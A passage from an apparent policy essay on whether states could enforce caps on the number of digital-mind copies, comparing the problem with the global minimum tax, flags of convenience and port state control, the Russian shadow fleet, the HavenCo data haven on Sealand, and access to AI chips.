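In January 2025 President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement, objecting to what he called extraterritorial jurisdiction over American income. The International Bar Association's *Unpicking Pillar Two* reports that his administration then threatened to retaliate against countries that charged top-up taxes. Lawmakers in Washington had prepared a "revenge tax" to do this. According to Grant Thornton, the United States dropped the revenge tax in return for a compromise, the "side-by-side" arrangement, which 147 countries and jurisdictions accepted in January 2026.

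For financial years starting in 2026 or later, groups with an American parent can opt out of the second and third rules in the table above, on the grounds that the United States already has its own minimum taxes on domestic and foreign profits. A&O Shearman's *The side-by-side package and the global minimum tax* names it as the only country on the OECD's list of qualifying countries. Others can apply in 2027 or 2028. Each country must also write the exemption into its own law, and some were still doing so in mid-2026. OECD Pillars, a site that tracks the rules, reports that Cyprus added the package to its official guidance in June.

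The FACT Coalition, which campaigns against tax avoidance, points out that the American tax is weaker against havens because it pools a company's foreign profits instead of assessing each country separately. Suppose a company earns €100 million in a haven at 5% and another €100 million in Germany at 25%. It pays €30 million on €200 million, an average of 15%. A 15% minimum applied country by country would add €10 million in tax on the haven profits, while the same minimum applied to the average would add nothing. The gap is large, since American multinationals account for about 40% of all profit shifting, according to the EU Tax Observatory. The OECD's revenue estimate for 2024 predates this gap.

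Under the arrangement, American companies must still pay domestic top-up taxes in countries that have them, according to the OECD's *Tax Challenges Arising from the Digitalisation of the Economy* (2026), which contains the full text. Ireland and Guernsey can therefore go on charging them 15%. If a haven decides not to, no other country can collect the tax instead under the common rules. The text also commits the members to a review by 2029, which will look for companies that restructure to use the exemption and for profits building up in low-tax places without a top-up tax. Zorka Milin of the FACT Coalition told the International Bar Association that the package "simultaneously waters down and preserves" the tax.

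In both systems a large state got better terms than it would have allowed a small one. The United States could make foreign banks report to it because they needed access to its market, and it never had to report as much in return. It got its companies exempted from most of the minimum tax because other governments feared its retaliation. Blacklists and similar pressure have worked mostly on small havens. A cap on copies would face the same problem on a larger scale if the United States or China, the two countries expected to produce most digital minds, stayed outside it. The tax compromise suggests a partial remedy, since other countries could still apply their own caps to American-owned copies on their soil even if the United States refused to limit its companies' copies abroad.

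### Charging owners for copies abroad

A capping state could borrow the idea of a top-up and charge its residents for every copy they own above the limit, wherever it runs. Marlow, the invented translation firm from the previous section, would make $2 million a year by obeying a cap of 100 copies, or $12 million by moving 1,000 copies to a haven, if it could still sell to customers at home. Running 1,000 copies would put it 900 over the limit. A charge of just over $11,100 a year on each extra copy would cost it more than $10 million, making it more profitable to obey the cap.

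Havens would have much less reason to cooperate with this charge than with the minimum tax. Guernsey can collect 15% because most of its multinationals stay and pay. A charge high enough to enforce a cap would drive Marlow away, so a haven that imposed it would lose a customer and collect nothing. A haven might willingly collect a lower charge, say $5,000 a copy, but Marlow would then keep all 1,000 copies running. The haven might also quietly return the money through cheap electricity. The OECD already monitors whether governments hand back the minimum tax through such benefits.

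Whether a lower charge is good enough depends on what the cap is for. If the aim is to pay for a safety net, money from Marlow's copies could serve it, provided the capping state, not the haven, receives that money. If the aim is to prevent miserable lives, collecting tax on 1,000 copies makes the outcome no better.

The capping state could collect the full charge without the haven's help, as Germany can from Aster. It would need to know how many copies Marlow had abroad, and Marlow would have to remain within its reach. An owner who emigrated might escape the charge. The minimum tax's third rule partly deals with this problem by letting other countries where a group operates collect what its home country does not. A similar rule for copies would let the countries where Marlow does business collect the charge, though each would need a reliable count of the copies.

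The estimate that 34% of foreign profits go to havens is a poor guide to how many copies would move abroad to escape a cap that counts copies by where they run. A company can shift a billion dollars of profit by signing a contract between two subsidiaries, and a small island can receive it with a few accountants and a registered address. Running a million copies there would require chips, buildings and a great deal of electricity.

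It is much more relevant to a cap that counts copies by owner or by original mind, because Marlow could evade either kind of cap on paper, much as Europeans with Swiss accounts seem to have done in 2005.

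## Flags of convenience and control at the port

A company can change which country's law governs a ship by filing papers, much as it can shift profits by signing a contract. But the ship has to dock to earn money, and the port's government can inspect it no matter where it is registered.

Suppose a company in Athens owns a cargo ship, registers it in Liberia, hires a crew from the Philippines and carries Brazilian ore to China. On the high seas the ship is almost entirely under the law of Liberia, its flag state, even if it never goes there. Liberia is responsible for enforcing rules on the ship's safety and its crew's working conditions.

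### What a registry sells

Closed registries accept only ships with ties to the country through their owners or crew, while open registries also accept foreign ships, according to *Registration of ships and fraudulent registration matters* by the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping. An open registry typically offers low taxes and the freedom to hire a crew from anywhere. In return, its government collects fees, for the same reasons that small states become tax havens. Trade unions call this kind of registration a flag of convenience. The largest registries also compete on service, and The Maritime Executive's *Big Three* (2026) describes them as round-the-clock organisations that offer predictable prices and a good safety record.

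Three of these registries held about 45% of the world's shipping capacity at the start of 2026, according to UNCTAD's *Maritime and other transport*. The world's ships could carry 2.5 billion tons, including 447 million under Liberia's flag, 350 million under Panama's and 318 million under the Marshall Islands'. The largest owners were in Greece, China and Japan.

The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea requires a "genuine link" between a ship and its flag state, but it doesn't define the link and lets each state set its own conditions for registration. A 1986 treaty would have required flag states to have a national stake in the ownership or crewing of their ships, but too few states ratified it for it to take effect. In 1999 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea weakened the requirement further in a case about the tanker *Saiga*. It ruled that the link is meant to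 make flag states carry out their duties, and that other states can't use its absence to challenge a registration.

The IMO now focuses on whether flag states control their ships rather than which ships they accept. Its Legal Committee approved guidelines on registration in April 2026, but The Maritime Executive's *IMO passes major reform of ship registration process* (2026) notes that no binding international framework exists.

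A cap set per original mind could fail in the same way if a treaty let states register a copy as a new person only once it had "genuinely" diverged from the original, but left each state to define genuine divergence.

### How port state control works

A country's ports are part of its territory, so it can set conditions for ships that want to use them. Under the Paris Memorandum of Understanding (Paris MoU), 27 countries, nearly all European, coordinate their inspections of foreign ships. They suspended a 28th member, Russia, in 2022. The system is called port state control, and it works as follows:

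1. A shared database rates each ship's risk from facts such as its age, type, flag, operator and past inspections. Riskier ships face more frequent inspections.
2. An officer boards the ship in port, checks its certificates and looks it over. If something seems wrong, the officer inspects it in more detail.
3. The officer orders the owner to fix any faults. If the ship is unsafe to sail, the officer detains it until the owner has made repairs, and it earns nothing in the meantime.
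4. The Paris MoU publishes the results for each ship. It also uses three years of results to put each flag on a White, Grey or Black List.
5. Ports across the region can ban a ship that has several detentions, sails away from a detention or fails to turn up at an agreed repair yard.

The Paris MoU's *Port State Control* (2026) reports 16,474 inspections in 2025. Officers found faults in 9,879 of them (60%) and detained the ship in 688 (4.18%). Member countries also issued 19 bans. The detention rate was close to 3.9% in 2016 and 2017 and had fallen to about 3% by 2019.

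The lists allow for chance. The Paris MoU treats a 7% detention rate as acceptable, and a flag goes on the Black List if its detentions exceed

0.07*N* + 0.5 + 1.645 × √(0.07 × 0.93 × *N*),

where *N* is the number of inspections over three years. Cameroon's ships had 138 inspections, which gives a limit of 15 detentions, and they had 44. To reach the White List, a flag must be below 7% by a similar margin. For Panama's 5,731 inspections this meant at most 369 detentions, and it had 338.

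A place on the White List lets a registry's better ships qualify as low risk, so they lose less time to inspections. Owners of well-run ships therefore have a reason to avoid a bad flag, and a registry that wants their business has a reason to expel bad ships. The port states create this incentive without any power over the registry.

### Safety and labour records

The table shows how often Paris MoU officers detained ships under selected flags in 2025. All except the Dutch and Greek flags belong to open registries.

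| Flag | Inspections | Detention rate | List |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 832 | 1.6% | White |
| Malta | 1,225 | 2.7% | White |
| Marshall Islands | 1,657 | 3.3% | White |
| Greece | 168 | 3.6% | White |
| Liberia | 2,221 | 4.7% | White |
| Panama | 1,891 | 5.4% | White |
| Palau | 146 | 14.4% | Black |
| Comoros | 89 | 23.6% | Black |
| Cameroon | 35 | 34.3% | Black |

Open registries include both respectable flags and the worst ones. The International Chamber of Shipping, which represents shipowners, scores flag states on 19 criteria, and MarineLink's *ICS Publishes 2025-2026 Flag State Performance Table* (2026) reports that the five largest open registries each have at most one potential weakness. The table can't show how much of the difference between flags the registries cause. Owners of old ships tend to choose cheap, undemanding flags, and those ships would probably fail more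 inspections under any flag.

Panama shows that a registry can improve. While Panama was on the Grey List, Lloyd's List reported that its registry had removed ships involved in sanctioned oil trades and set age limits, and that its fleet had shrunk by 1.9%. Its detention rate, calculated from the Paris MoU's figures, fell from about 7% in 2023 to 5.2% in 2024, and Panama is now on the White List. The removals may have helped, but the figures don't separate their effect from that of other changes.

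The evidence on labour is weaker. In late 2024 officers paid special attention to wages and employment contracts on 3,863 ships, and detained only 30 of them for problems in those areas. Most crews may be paid properly, or officers who are aboard for a few hours may rarely find out when they aren't. Human Rights at Sea's *Paris MoU report highlights Maritime Labour Convention non-compliance* is more pessimistic, arguing that seafarers' conditions have changed little in decades. In Chambers's *IMO counts 529 vessels flying false flags*, David Heindel of the International Transport Workers' Federation argues that confusion over which state is responsible for a ship is built into the industry's business model.

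### The sanctioned oil fleet

Port state control is much less effective against ships that don't need to enter the inspecting countries' ports. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the European Union banned most imports of Russian oil. The G7 countries and their allies also barred their shipping and insurance firms from helping move Russian oil sold above a set price. Traders responded by buying old tankers and running them without those firms. Together with tankers that already carried Iranian and Venezuelan oil, these ships make up the shadow fleet.

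The fleet's size depends on how it is defined. S&P Global (2025) counted 940 tankers able to carry at least 27,000 tons, 17% of all tankers of that size. The data firm Windward, which includes any vessel in a sanctioned trade, counted more than 2,100 in early 2026, according to Riviera's *New guidelines on ship registration aim to cut fraudulent registration*. Broekhuizen's *Op-Ed*, written for the shipbroker Poten & Partners in August 2026, gives a reasonable current estimate of 1,000 to 1,500 tankers.

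Broekhuizen also estimates that these ships carry 65–70% of Russia's seaborne oil exports. France's defence minister put their share of all Russian oil exports at 80%, according to EU Insider's *Europe Agrees to Board More Shadow-Fleet Tankers*. That looks too high, at least for crude oil, because Lin (2026) found that tankers with owners, operators, flags or insurers in the G7 and allied countries carried 36.2% of Russia's crude exports in July, which leaves at most 64% for the shadow fleet.

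Western governments sanctioned individual ships and pressed registries to strike them off, but many ships changed flag. *Flags of inconvenience* (2025), by the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air (CREA), found that 134 ships did so within three months of being sanctioned. According to Global Trade Review's *Russian vessels using false flags to transport billions worth of sanctioned oil*, six registries that had no ships carrying Russian oil before the invasion had at least ten each by September 2025. Other owners used forged papers. The most common false flag CREA found, used by 24 ships, was that of Malawi, a landlocked country with no ship registry.

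By November 2026, the IMO had identified 587 ships of all kinds under false flags, up from 529 in April (Schuler, *IMO Identifies Nearly 600 Ships Flying False Flags as Maritime Fraud Expands*, 2026). Among the tankers that CREA tracks, however, the number fell from 101 in October 2025 to 45 at the end of June (FleetLeaks, *Europe's Crackdown on False-Flagged Ships Yields Results*, 2026).

A false flag is risky because a warship may board a ship on the high seas if it has good reason to think the ship has no nationality. European and British authorities boarded and detained about 13 tankers in their coastal waters in the first half of 2026. But the right to board does not include a right to seize. On 1 December Spanish sailors boarded the tanker *Soufia 1* in the Arabian Sea, confirmed that it had no valid flag, and let it sail on, according to gCaptain's *EU Releases Stateless Shadow Fleet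 Tanker Following Landmark Indian Ocean Boarding* (2026). Seizure can also leave a government holding a ship and its cargo for months. British forces took the *Smyrtos* in the English Channel in June, and in December it was still anchored off southern England with more than 113,000 tonnes of oil aboard, according to Schuler's *UK-Seized Shadow Fleet Tanker Still Laden With Russian Oil* (2026). More than 20 countries agreed on 4 December to step up boardings, according to gCaptain's *More Than 20 Nations Agree to Step Up Boardings* (2026).

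The boardings have pushed tankers towards the Russian flag, which Western navies are reluctant to challenge. The Insider's *More than 100 “shadow fleet” oil tankers have switched* (2026) reports that CREA counted 107 tankers that moved to it between January 2025 and June 2026. The pace slowed after January, and RUSI's *Is the Shadow Fleet Rallying ‘Round the Russian Flag?* suggested that Russia might not want the whole fleet. But another 86 ships joined from July to early October, according to FleetLeaks' *Russia Absorbs Shadow Fleet Tankers at Record Pace* (2026). Foreign warships generally need Russia's consent to board these ships on the high seas, and the Russian navy has begun to escort some of them.

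Insurance is another weak point. Many shadow tankers lack the oil-spill cover from established insurers that most ordinary tankers have, which gives coastal states someone to claim against. FleetLeaks' *Shadow Tankers Rise* (2026) describes the *Caroline Bezengi*, which ran aground off Oman carrying 800,000 barrels of Russian crude. Its registered owner had already dissolved, its flag state had suspended the registry for fraud, and no insurer had come forward to pay for a clean-up that could cost $200–500 million.

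This pressure has changed who carries the oil more than how much is exported. Lin (2026), in *Russia tanker operators step in as others in non-G7 fleet retreat*, reports that Chinese firms' tankers carried less oil from Russian ports after some registries became stricter, falling from 24.7 million barrels in January to 20.2 million in June. Russian firms increased their shipments over the same months. Broekhuizen finds that Russia has largely maintained its crude exports, which rose in 2026. The rise had other causes, including a temporary American waiver of some sanctions and Ukrainian attacks on refineries, which left Russia with more crude to export.

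Russia's seaborne oil trade survives mainly because it can avoid hostile ports. China and India, which have not imposed sanctions on Russia, take more than 80% of its seaborne crude. The Paris MoU acknowledges that ships can escape its regular inspections by passing through its members' waters without calling at a port. Safety inspections are still harder to avoid than sanctions, because similar agreements cover ports in Asia, Africa, Latin America and elsewhere, and the United States runs its own inspections. Ports can therefore enforce a rule on foreign ships if the ships need to enter them and the other ports that matter to the trade apply the same rule.

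### What the port would be for a copy

The closest equivalent to a port for a copy in a haven is the point where its work reaches a customer. A capping state could bar foreign firms from selling to its customers unless they obeyed its cap everywhere. But as with the sales ban on Marlow, the invented translation firm, a firm could give up that market and keep running the copies that served customers elsewhere, like tankers bound for India.

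The comparison with ships is weakest at inspection. The whole ship enters port, so an officer can test its lifeboats and look at its crew's cabins. Marlow sends only its translations, which look the same whether the tenth copy or the thousandth wrote them. An officer can also judge a ship's lifeboats without checking any other ship, but a cap applies to the total number of copies, so an inspector would have to know how many Marlow ran everywhere else.

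The capping state could ask for a certificate from an auditor who had counted the copies in the haven. Shipping relies on similar auditors, called classification societies, which survey ships and issue certificates for flag states. The Paris MoU scores these societies on how often their ships have serious faults for which the society bears some responsibility. Between 2023 and 2025, officers detained ships over such faults in 26 of 18,350 inspections (about 0.14%) involving DNV, one of the largest societies, and in 35 of 342 (about 10%) involving a group of minor societies. Port officers catch careless societies by boarding the ships they have certified. Capping states could score auditors of copies too, but nobody could check the auditors' counts this way unless the haven let independent inspectors into its data centres.

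The penalty would also be milder. Detention stops a ship from earning anything, while a ban on Marlow's translations would leave its copies free to work for someone else. Marlow might also sell through a third-country reseller, which could pass the translations off as its own, whereas 113,000 tonnes of oil on a tanker in the English Channel is much harder to hide.

Some copies would still have to run where the capping state could inspect them. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a copy operating a crane from 10,000 kilometres away would wait at least a tenth of a second between sending a command and seeing its effect. For work that needs faster reactions, the owner would have to run the copy nearby. Translation, legal advice and most office work can tolerate the delay.

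A copy that wanted to vote or claim benefits in a capping state would also need that state to admit it, much as a ship needs permission to enter a port.

Judging by the shadow fleet, if capping states pressured copy havens one at a time, some would probably give in, as Panama did, but others could take their place, and a great power might eventually shelter the copies that nobody else would accept. A hosting haven's customers would find it harder to move than shipowners do, because a data centre has to stay where it is, whereas a tanker can sail under its new flag the same day.

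## Data havens and the failure of HavenCo on Sealand

Files in a data centre can be moved across a border in minutes. In the 1970s, governments began to worry about the rise of data havens, countries with permissive data laws and enough computers and network links to store and process data for foreigners. The best-known attempt to build one, a company called HavenCo, launched in 2000 and had all but collapsed within three years. Its failure offers only limited reassurance to states that want to cap copies of digital minds, because some of the reasons for it would not apply to a copy haven.

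### Early fears about data havens

In 1970, the West German state of Hesse began regulating the privacy of computerised records, probably before any other jurisdiction, according to *Electronic Publishing and Information Flows*. Other jurisdictions soon passed similar laws. These laws set standards for databases inside each jurisdiction's territory, so a company could avoid them by keeping its database elsewhere. *Sealand, HavenCo, and the Rule of Law* (Grimmelmann 2012) recounts that some companies shipped computers and storage media to countries with looser laws. An association of German detective agencies decided to move its records to Luxembourg.

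In 1978 Adrian Norman, a British management consultant, published a spoof feasibility study for "Project Goldfish", a business that would store data for clients worldwide as discreetly as a Swiss bank holds money. Norman expected small countries to welcome this business, as some already welcomed foreigners who wanted to avoid tax.

Governments could respond by agreeing on common privacy standards or by restricting which data left the country, and many chose restrictions. For instance, a 1995 European Union directive required member states to limit transfers of personal data to countries that did not protect it adequately. A company could no longer escape a privacy law by mailing its data tapes to an island, because the transfer was itself illegal.

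Capping states could likewise let the file of a digital mind leave only for countries with a comparable cap. This would probably work less well for minds than for customer records. A company that sells to Europeans keeps collecting new data about them, so it would have to break the transfer rule repeatedly, often from an office that inspectors can visit. The file of a mind has to get out only once, because a haven can then make a million more copies itself. An upload who emigrates would also take her own file with her, and a state could prevent that only by stopping her from leaving.

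### What HavenCo offered

By the 1990s some people had come to see data havens as a good thing. The cypherpunks, a loose group of programmers and libertarians, wanted to use encryption to make government limits on speech unenforceable. Two of them, Sean Hastings and Ryan Lackey, met on the Caribbean island of Anguilla in 1998 and later founded HavenCo with Hastings's wife, Jo. Lackey (2003) gave an insider's account in *HavenCo* after leaving the company. Grimmelmann combines it with company documents, press reports and British government files.

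Anguilla already had a data haven of sorts. In a later talk, Lackey recalled that a neighbour's small hosting company there kept American driving-licence records for longer than American law allowed. But Anguilla banned pornography and gambling, its courts could shut a company down, and Hastings thought its government was corrupt.

The founders chose Sealand instead. Sealand is a Second World War gun platform, 120 by 50 feet, on two concrete legs in the North Sea seven miles off the English coast. Roy Bates, a former pirate radio broadcaster, occupied it in the 1960s and declared it an independent principality. No other country officially recognises it. A court found in 1968 that a British firearms law did not apply there, but Britain extended its territorial waters in 1987 to include the platform.

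HavenCo would rent out servers under Sealand's law, which the founders expected to be extremely permissive. Its own rules banned only a few things, such as spam, hacking and child pornography. The founders thought a typical customer would be a company that wanted to keep its records beyond the reach of a court order. They planned to post armed guards and fill the server rooms with nitrogen, so that people could enter only with breathing equipment. If attackers took the platform, the staff would switch off the machines and destroy them if necessary. As a last resort, HavenCo would accept British law and carry on as an ordinary hosting company.

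*Wired* magazine put HavenCo's launch on its cover in 2000. One projection in the business plan put annual revenue at $65 million by the end of the third year. The founders hoped to take the company public at a valuation of $500 million.

### What customers got

The table compares the plans with what Lackey and Grimmelmann say the company achieved.

| | Planned | Delivered |
|---|---|---|
| Network link | 155 megabits per second by cable | 128 kilobits per second by satellite at first, then 8 megabits from January 2001 |
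| Equipment | Secure rooms full of servers in one of the legs | Five mostly empty racks |
| Staff | 19 by the end of the first year | Often one or two people on the platform |
| Finances | Revenue of up to $65 million by the third year | Roughly break-even in 2001, with salaries unpaid |

HavenCo's first satellite link had less than a thousandth of the planned capacity. It was about as fast as a good home connection at the time, and every customer had to share it. The company later got a better link through the telecoms firm Winstar, but Winstar went bankrupt and Sealand lost that connection for more than two months. The replacement satellite link added a delay of over half a second, and many customers left.

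HavenCo only ever had about ten customers, most of them gambling sites. Its cheapest plan cost $750 a month, and Lackey estimated that its prices were about ten times those of comparable hosting on land. He blames much of this on the dot-com crash. The founders had built the business around a bandwidth price of roughly $3,000 per megabit. By the time HavenCo had cut its own cost to about $500, the market price had fallen to around $10. The company was also badly run. At the height of the publicity, nobody answered its sales emails because the founders were arguing about which software to use for customer enquiries.

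HavenCo's relationship with Sealand broke down in 2002. Alex Tan, a Malaysian entrepreneur, wanted to stream films from legally bought DVDs, with only one customer at a time watching each disc. An American court had already ruled against a similar music service. Advisers to the Bates family warned of bad publicity, and the family feared that the United States would press Britain to act against Sealand, so they turned Tan down. Lackey wondered whether people who worried so much about publicity believed in their own independence, and decided to leave.

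That November the family agreed to take over HavenCo, issue shares to its investors and repay its debts. Lackey says they broke the agreement within five days, kept servers he had left behind, and never repaid $220,000. Roy's son Michael Bates, who was nominally HavenCo's chief executive, disputes this and says he too put a lot of time and effort into the company for almost no return. Under the family's control, HavenCo adopted much stricter rules, including a ban on copyright infringement. Its website went offline in 2008.

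Lackey also suspects that the new managers moved the servers ashore without telling anyone. Signals came back too quickly to have travelled to the platform, and a large fire there in 2006 apparently didn't interrupt the service. If so, customers were paying extra for Sealand's law while their data was subject to the law of Britain or some other ordinary country.

### Competing explanations

In their 2006 book *Who Controls the Internet?*, the law professors Jack Goldsmith and Tim Wu treat HavenCo as a lesson in state power. They argue that a government that can't reach a server abroad can still reach the intermediaries its owner needs, especially banks. Jonathan Zittrain makes a similar point about internet service providers. In *Tech Firms Are Not Sovereigns*, Woods later credited Goldsmith and Wu's wider argument with showing that some early enthusiasts were wrong to predict that the internet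 would end state sovereignty.

It fits HavenCo less well, because no government ever cut the company off. Lackey says legal pressure was never an issue and remembers only a few half-hearted threats, mostly over civil matters. Banks still mattered, because HavenCo had no way to process payments for its customers. A gambling site therefore had to set up a company and a bank account in another country, and then usually rented a server there too. State power also had an effect without being used, since the Bates family rejected Tan's business merely because they expected American pressure.

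Grimmelmann thinks HavenCo suffered from too little law. The company wanted to escape other countries' laws, but it needed international law to keep Britain away and Sealand's law to protect it from Sealand, and neither helped much. Sealand's constitution gave its prince the final say over legislation and the courts, and fewer than ten people lived on the platform. In a blog post, *Sealand and HavenCo Part IV*, Grimmelmann argues that HavenCo couldn't go to a foreign court without wrecking its business, because a London court that could order Sealand to return some servers could also order it to hand over customers' data.

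This explains HavenCo's end better than it explains its failure to grow. The company had stopped paying salaries before the family took it over. Even if Sealand had had a fair court, investors would have kept their shares in a slow, expensive hosting service with about ten customers.

I think weak demand was the more basic cause, and Grimmelmann gives several reasons for it. The typical customer HavenCo had in mind would have gained little by moving its data. Suppose an American company keeps its emails on Sealand and a court in New York demands them. The court can't seize the emails itself, but it can order the company's directors to retrieve them and jail the directors for contempt if they refuse. To be safe, the company would have to move its people and assets abroad too, and Sealand had no room for them.

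Other customers found countries on land whose laws allowed what they wanted to host. American servers could host hate speech that was illegal in much of Europe, and European servers could host gambling sites that were illegal in the United States. The only client HavenCo publicly confirmed, the Tibetan government in exile, later moved its website to a host in Arkansas.

People willing to break the law had even cheaper options. A criminal could rent a server with a stolen credit card or hijack other people's computers. Music fans could use Napster, a free file-sharing service that started a year before HavenCo, and most weren't worried enough about lawsuits to pay for anonymity.

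### Bunkers and artificial islands

A later venture, CyberBunker, had plenty of customers. In 2013 Herman-Johan Xennt bought a former military bunker in Traben-Trarbach, a small town in western Germany. The data centre inside hosted Wall Street Market, then the world's second-largest online drug market, and many other illegal sites. More than 600 police officers raided the bunker in September 2019, according to Data Center Dynamics' *German court convicts eight over illegal bulletproof data center*.

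Two years later a court in Trier convicted eight people of forming and belonging to a criminal organisation, according to Associated Press' *Germany* (2021). It acquitted them of aiding some 250,000 crimes that customers allegedly committed through the sites. The sentences ranged from one year to five years and nine months, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice largely upheld the convictions in September 2023, according to crypto.news' *Cyberbunker leaders face prison as appeal falls flat* (2023).

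CyberBunker is closer to the secret hosting of copies within a capping state than to a haven, because German law applied inside the bunker. The verdict suggests that such a state could punish the people who run a hidden data centre without proving that they knew about each forbidden copy.

Governments can also cooperate against hosts of this kind. The US Justice Department says that four people pleaded guilty to a racketeering conspiracy for providing hosting to cybercriminals, after an FBI investigation with critical help from Germany, Estonia and Britain. All of those countries have laws against cybercrime, but a copy haven would have no such reason to help, since the copies on its servers would be legal there.

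Some of the experts in Caviola and Saad's survey expected digital minds to move to the oceans, but the legal record is discouraging for anyone trying to build a private country there. Grimmelmann cites an American court that blocked a planned island nation on a reef off Florida, and an Italian court that upheld an order against a platform seven miles from the coast. The Convention on the Law of the Sea now gives a coastal state exclusive jurisdiction over artificial islands in its economic zone, which can extend 200 nautical miles from shore. Another of Grimmelmann's posts, *Sealand and HavenCo Part V*, concludes that existing nations have little interest in letting new competitors appear this way. A data centre on a ship would avoid this problem, but it would need a flag state willing to permit the copies.

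### Dependence on the host

The owner of a copy in a haven would depend on the host government just as HavenCo depended on the Bates family. A takeover could be far worse, because a government that seized a data centre full of digital minds would hold the minds themselves. It might make them work for the state, or run more copies of them. HavenCo's plan to switch off and destroy its machines would protect a secret file, but it could mean death for a running copy unless somebody had a backup elsewhere. HavenCo also hoped to keep customers' data encrypted even during processing, so that its own staff couldn't read it. Similar technology might protect copies from a host. HavenCo planned to use tamper-resistant servers as well, but it never had the money to install them.

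A real state would be a safer host than Sealand. Grimmelmann contrasts Sealand with Iceland, which set out in 2010 to become a haven for investigative journalism. Iceland has a police force, a parliament founded in 930 and a public that supports the policy. The countries that attract this sort of business tend to be well governed, as Dharmapala and Hines found for tax havens, so outright seizure is probably less likely than HavenCo's story suggests.

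A real state could be more likely than Sealand to turn away controversial customers to avoid trouble abroad. The Bates family had little to lose except their claim to a platform. A country with banks, exports and trade agreements has much more at stake and might give in sooner. It might even rely on a capping state for its defence. Sealand's head of security said in 2001 that Britain wouldn't allow a foreign power to seize the platform, so HavenCo was counting on Britain's protection while rejecting its law.

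In *Sealand and HavenCo Part V*, Grimmelmann's candidate for an ideal data haven is Kinakuta, a fictional sultanate in Neal Stephenson's novel *Cryptonomicon*. Kinakuta has so much oil that it can risk annoying other governments. Few real countries can do that, and the clearest examples are great powers.

An ordinary host could try to make its promises more credible by signing an investment treaty, which lets foreign companies claim compensation before an outside tribunal if the government seizes their property. HavenCo had no such protection. A treaty might not protect Marlow, the invented translation firm with 1,000 copies, because a company normally relies on a treaty between the host and its own home state. Marlow's home state has a cap and could refuse to protect an investment made solely to avoid it.

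Owners could also spread their copies across several havens. Lackey concluded from HavenCo's failure that "replication is key" and started a new hosting business with nine data centres. If Marlow divided its copies equally among five havens, a hostile government could take only 200 of them. But Marlow would need five willing hosts and would have to pay for facilities in each.

Growth makes a haven harder to protect. Lackey observes that a data haven with one or two obscure customers may go unnoticed, but each new customer makes it more likely that one of them will provoke a government. Similarly, a haven with a few hundred copies of digital minds might never attract much attention, but it also wouldn't weaken most caps much. A haven big enough to defeat a cap outright would generally be big enough for every capping state to know about it.

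### Suppliers and prices

A copy haven would also depend on suppliers, as HavenCo did. HavenCo lost its main internet connection when one company went bankrupt, without any government acting against it. A copy haven on land could limit the harm from such an accident by having several cables and its own power stations, but it would still need chips from abroad, and its customers would still need banks. The lack of payment services hurt HavenCo even though nobody was trying to block them, and states that cap digital minds would try to block a copy haven's.

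HavenCo's high prices came mostly from the platform and the company's tiny scale, so they may not recur, but prices matter a great deal to whether a haven can attract business. Suppose Marlow makes a profit of $20,000 a year from each copy at home, after paying for hosting. If a haven charged ten times the home price, as HavenCo did, the extra cost would be nine times what Marlow pays now. A forbidden copy would be worth running there only if hosting at home cost less than about $2,200 a year. A simple website costs less than that to host, but a mind that needed its own powerful chip would probably cost more.

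A large data centre in a country with cheap electricity shouldn't need such a markup. If home hosting cost $15,000 a year and the haven charged a fifth more, Marlow would pay an extra $3,000 per copy and still make $17,000 a year on each. A haven can therefore charge somewhat more than home hosting and still draw customers, provided the copies earn enough.

### Whether demand would be stronger

Of the causes of HavenCo's failure, weak demand is the least likely to affect copy havens. Most of HavenCo's potential customers wanted protection from a legal risk, and they could comply with the law or ignore it without losing much. A copy that does paid work brings in money every day it runs. For Marlow, complying with a cap of 100 copies means giving up the profit from 900 translators, or $18 million a year. No HavenCo customer is known to have had nearly that much to gain.

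A domestic court could still reduce this demand if the cap counted copies by owner. It could then order Marlow's directors to shut down the copies abroad, just as it can order a company to retrieve its emails from Sealand.

Competition from larger countries could also leave a small haven with few customers, as it did with HavenCo. If the United States or China stayed outside the cap and welcomed foreign firms, owners would have little reason to send their copies to an island, because they could use an established data centre in a country that nobody can easily intimidate. Small havens would matter most if nearly all the large countries had joined the cap, but those countries would then also have the most power to act against them.

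The nearest equivalent to Napster would be people running pirated copies at home. On Caviola and Saad's assumption about computing needs, one high-end AI chip is roughly enough for a digital mind. Anyone with such a chip and a stolen file could run a forbidden companion without a haven. Marlow couldn't hide its 900 extra translators so easily, because their chips would use as much electricity as hundreds of homes.

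## Whether a haven could obtain the computers

A haven would need a large data centre to host hundreds of thousands of forbidden copies. Most of what goes into one is available almost anywhere, but the best AI chips come from a few companies in a few countries, and the United States already restricts who may buy them. If those countries backed a cap, they could try to limit the supply of chips to havens.

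### What a large data centre needs

If a site delivered 100 megawatts to its computers, they would use about 880 gigawatt-hours a year, roughly as much as 80,000 American homes. A small country with spare hydroelectric or gas power could supply that. Cooling takes some extra electricity and usually water. The technology website DevX estimates that a site this size uses about 2 million litres of water a day, less than an Olympic swimming pool holds.

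The buildings can go up quickly. Tan, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues (2026), in *We Visited China’s Stargate in Inner Mongolia*, describe a campus whose first 120 megawatts were ready within a year, at a fifth of American costs. Construction on an island would probably be slower, since the zone around that campus had nearly 30,000 construction workers.

Poor network links ruined HavenCo's service, but they should be a smaller problem for a haven on land. If each of 100,000 copies sent 1,000 characters a second, far more than a translator needs, together they would send 800 megabits per second. That is a hundred times what HavenCo's better satellite link could carry, but one optical fibre could easily carry it.

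The haven could hire technicians from abroad. Replacement parts would have to come from the same suppliers as the chips, so capping states could cut off the supply, but the haven's computing capacity would decline slowly. If 5% of the chips failed each year and the haven could replace none of them, about 60% would still be running after ten years.

Getting the chips is much harder. They cost tens of thousands of dollars each and demand exceeds supply, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power behind AI. Even a haven that nobody opposed would have to compete for chips with the world's largest technology companies. Inference Magazine's *AI and Jurisdictional Choice* predicts that firms will choose where to run AI workers based on regulation, electricity prices and available computing power. A small haven could offer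 permissive regulation and cheap electricity by itself, but it would have to import the computing power.

### Where the chips are

Most AI computing power is in the United States. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of the computing power added worldwide since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. The American share rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same data. MUFG's *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026), a bank's summary, gives China 15%, the European Union less than 5%, and all other countries combined 5%.

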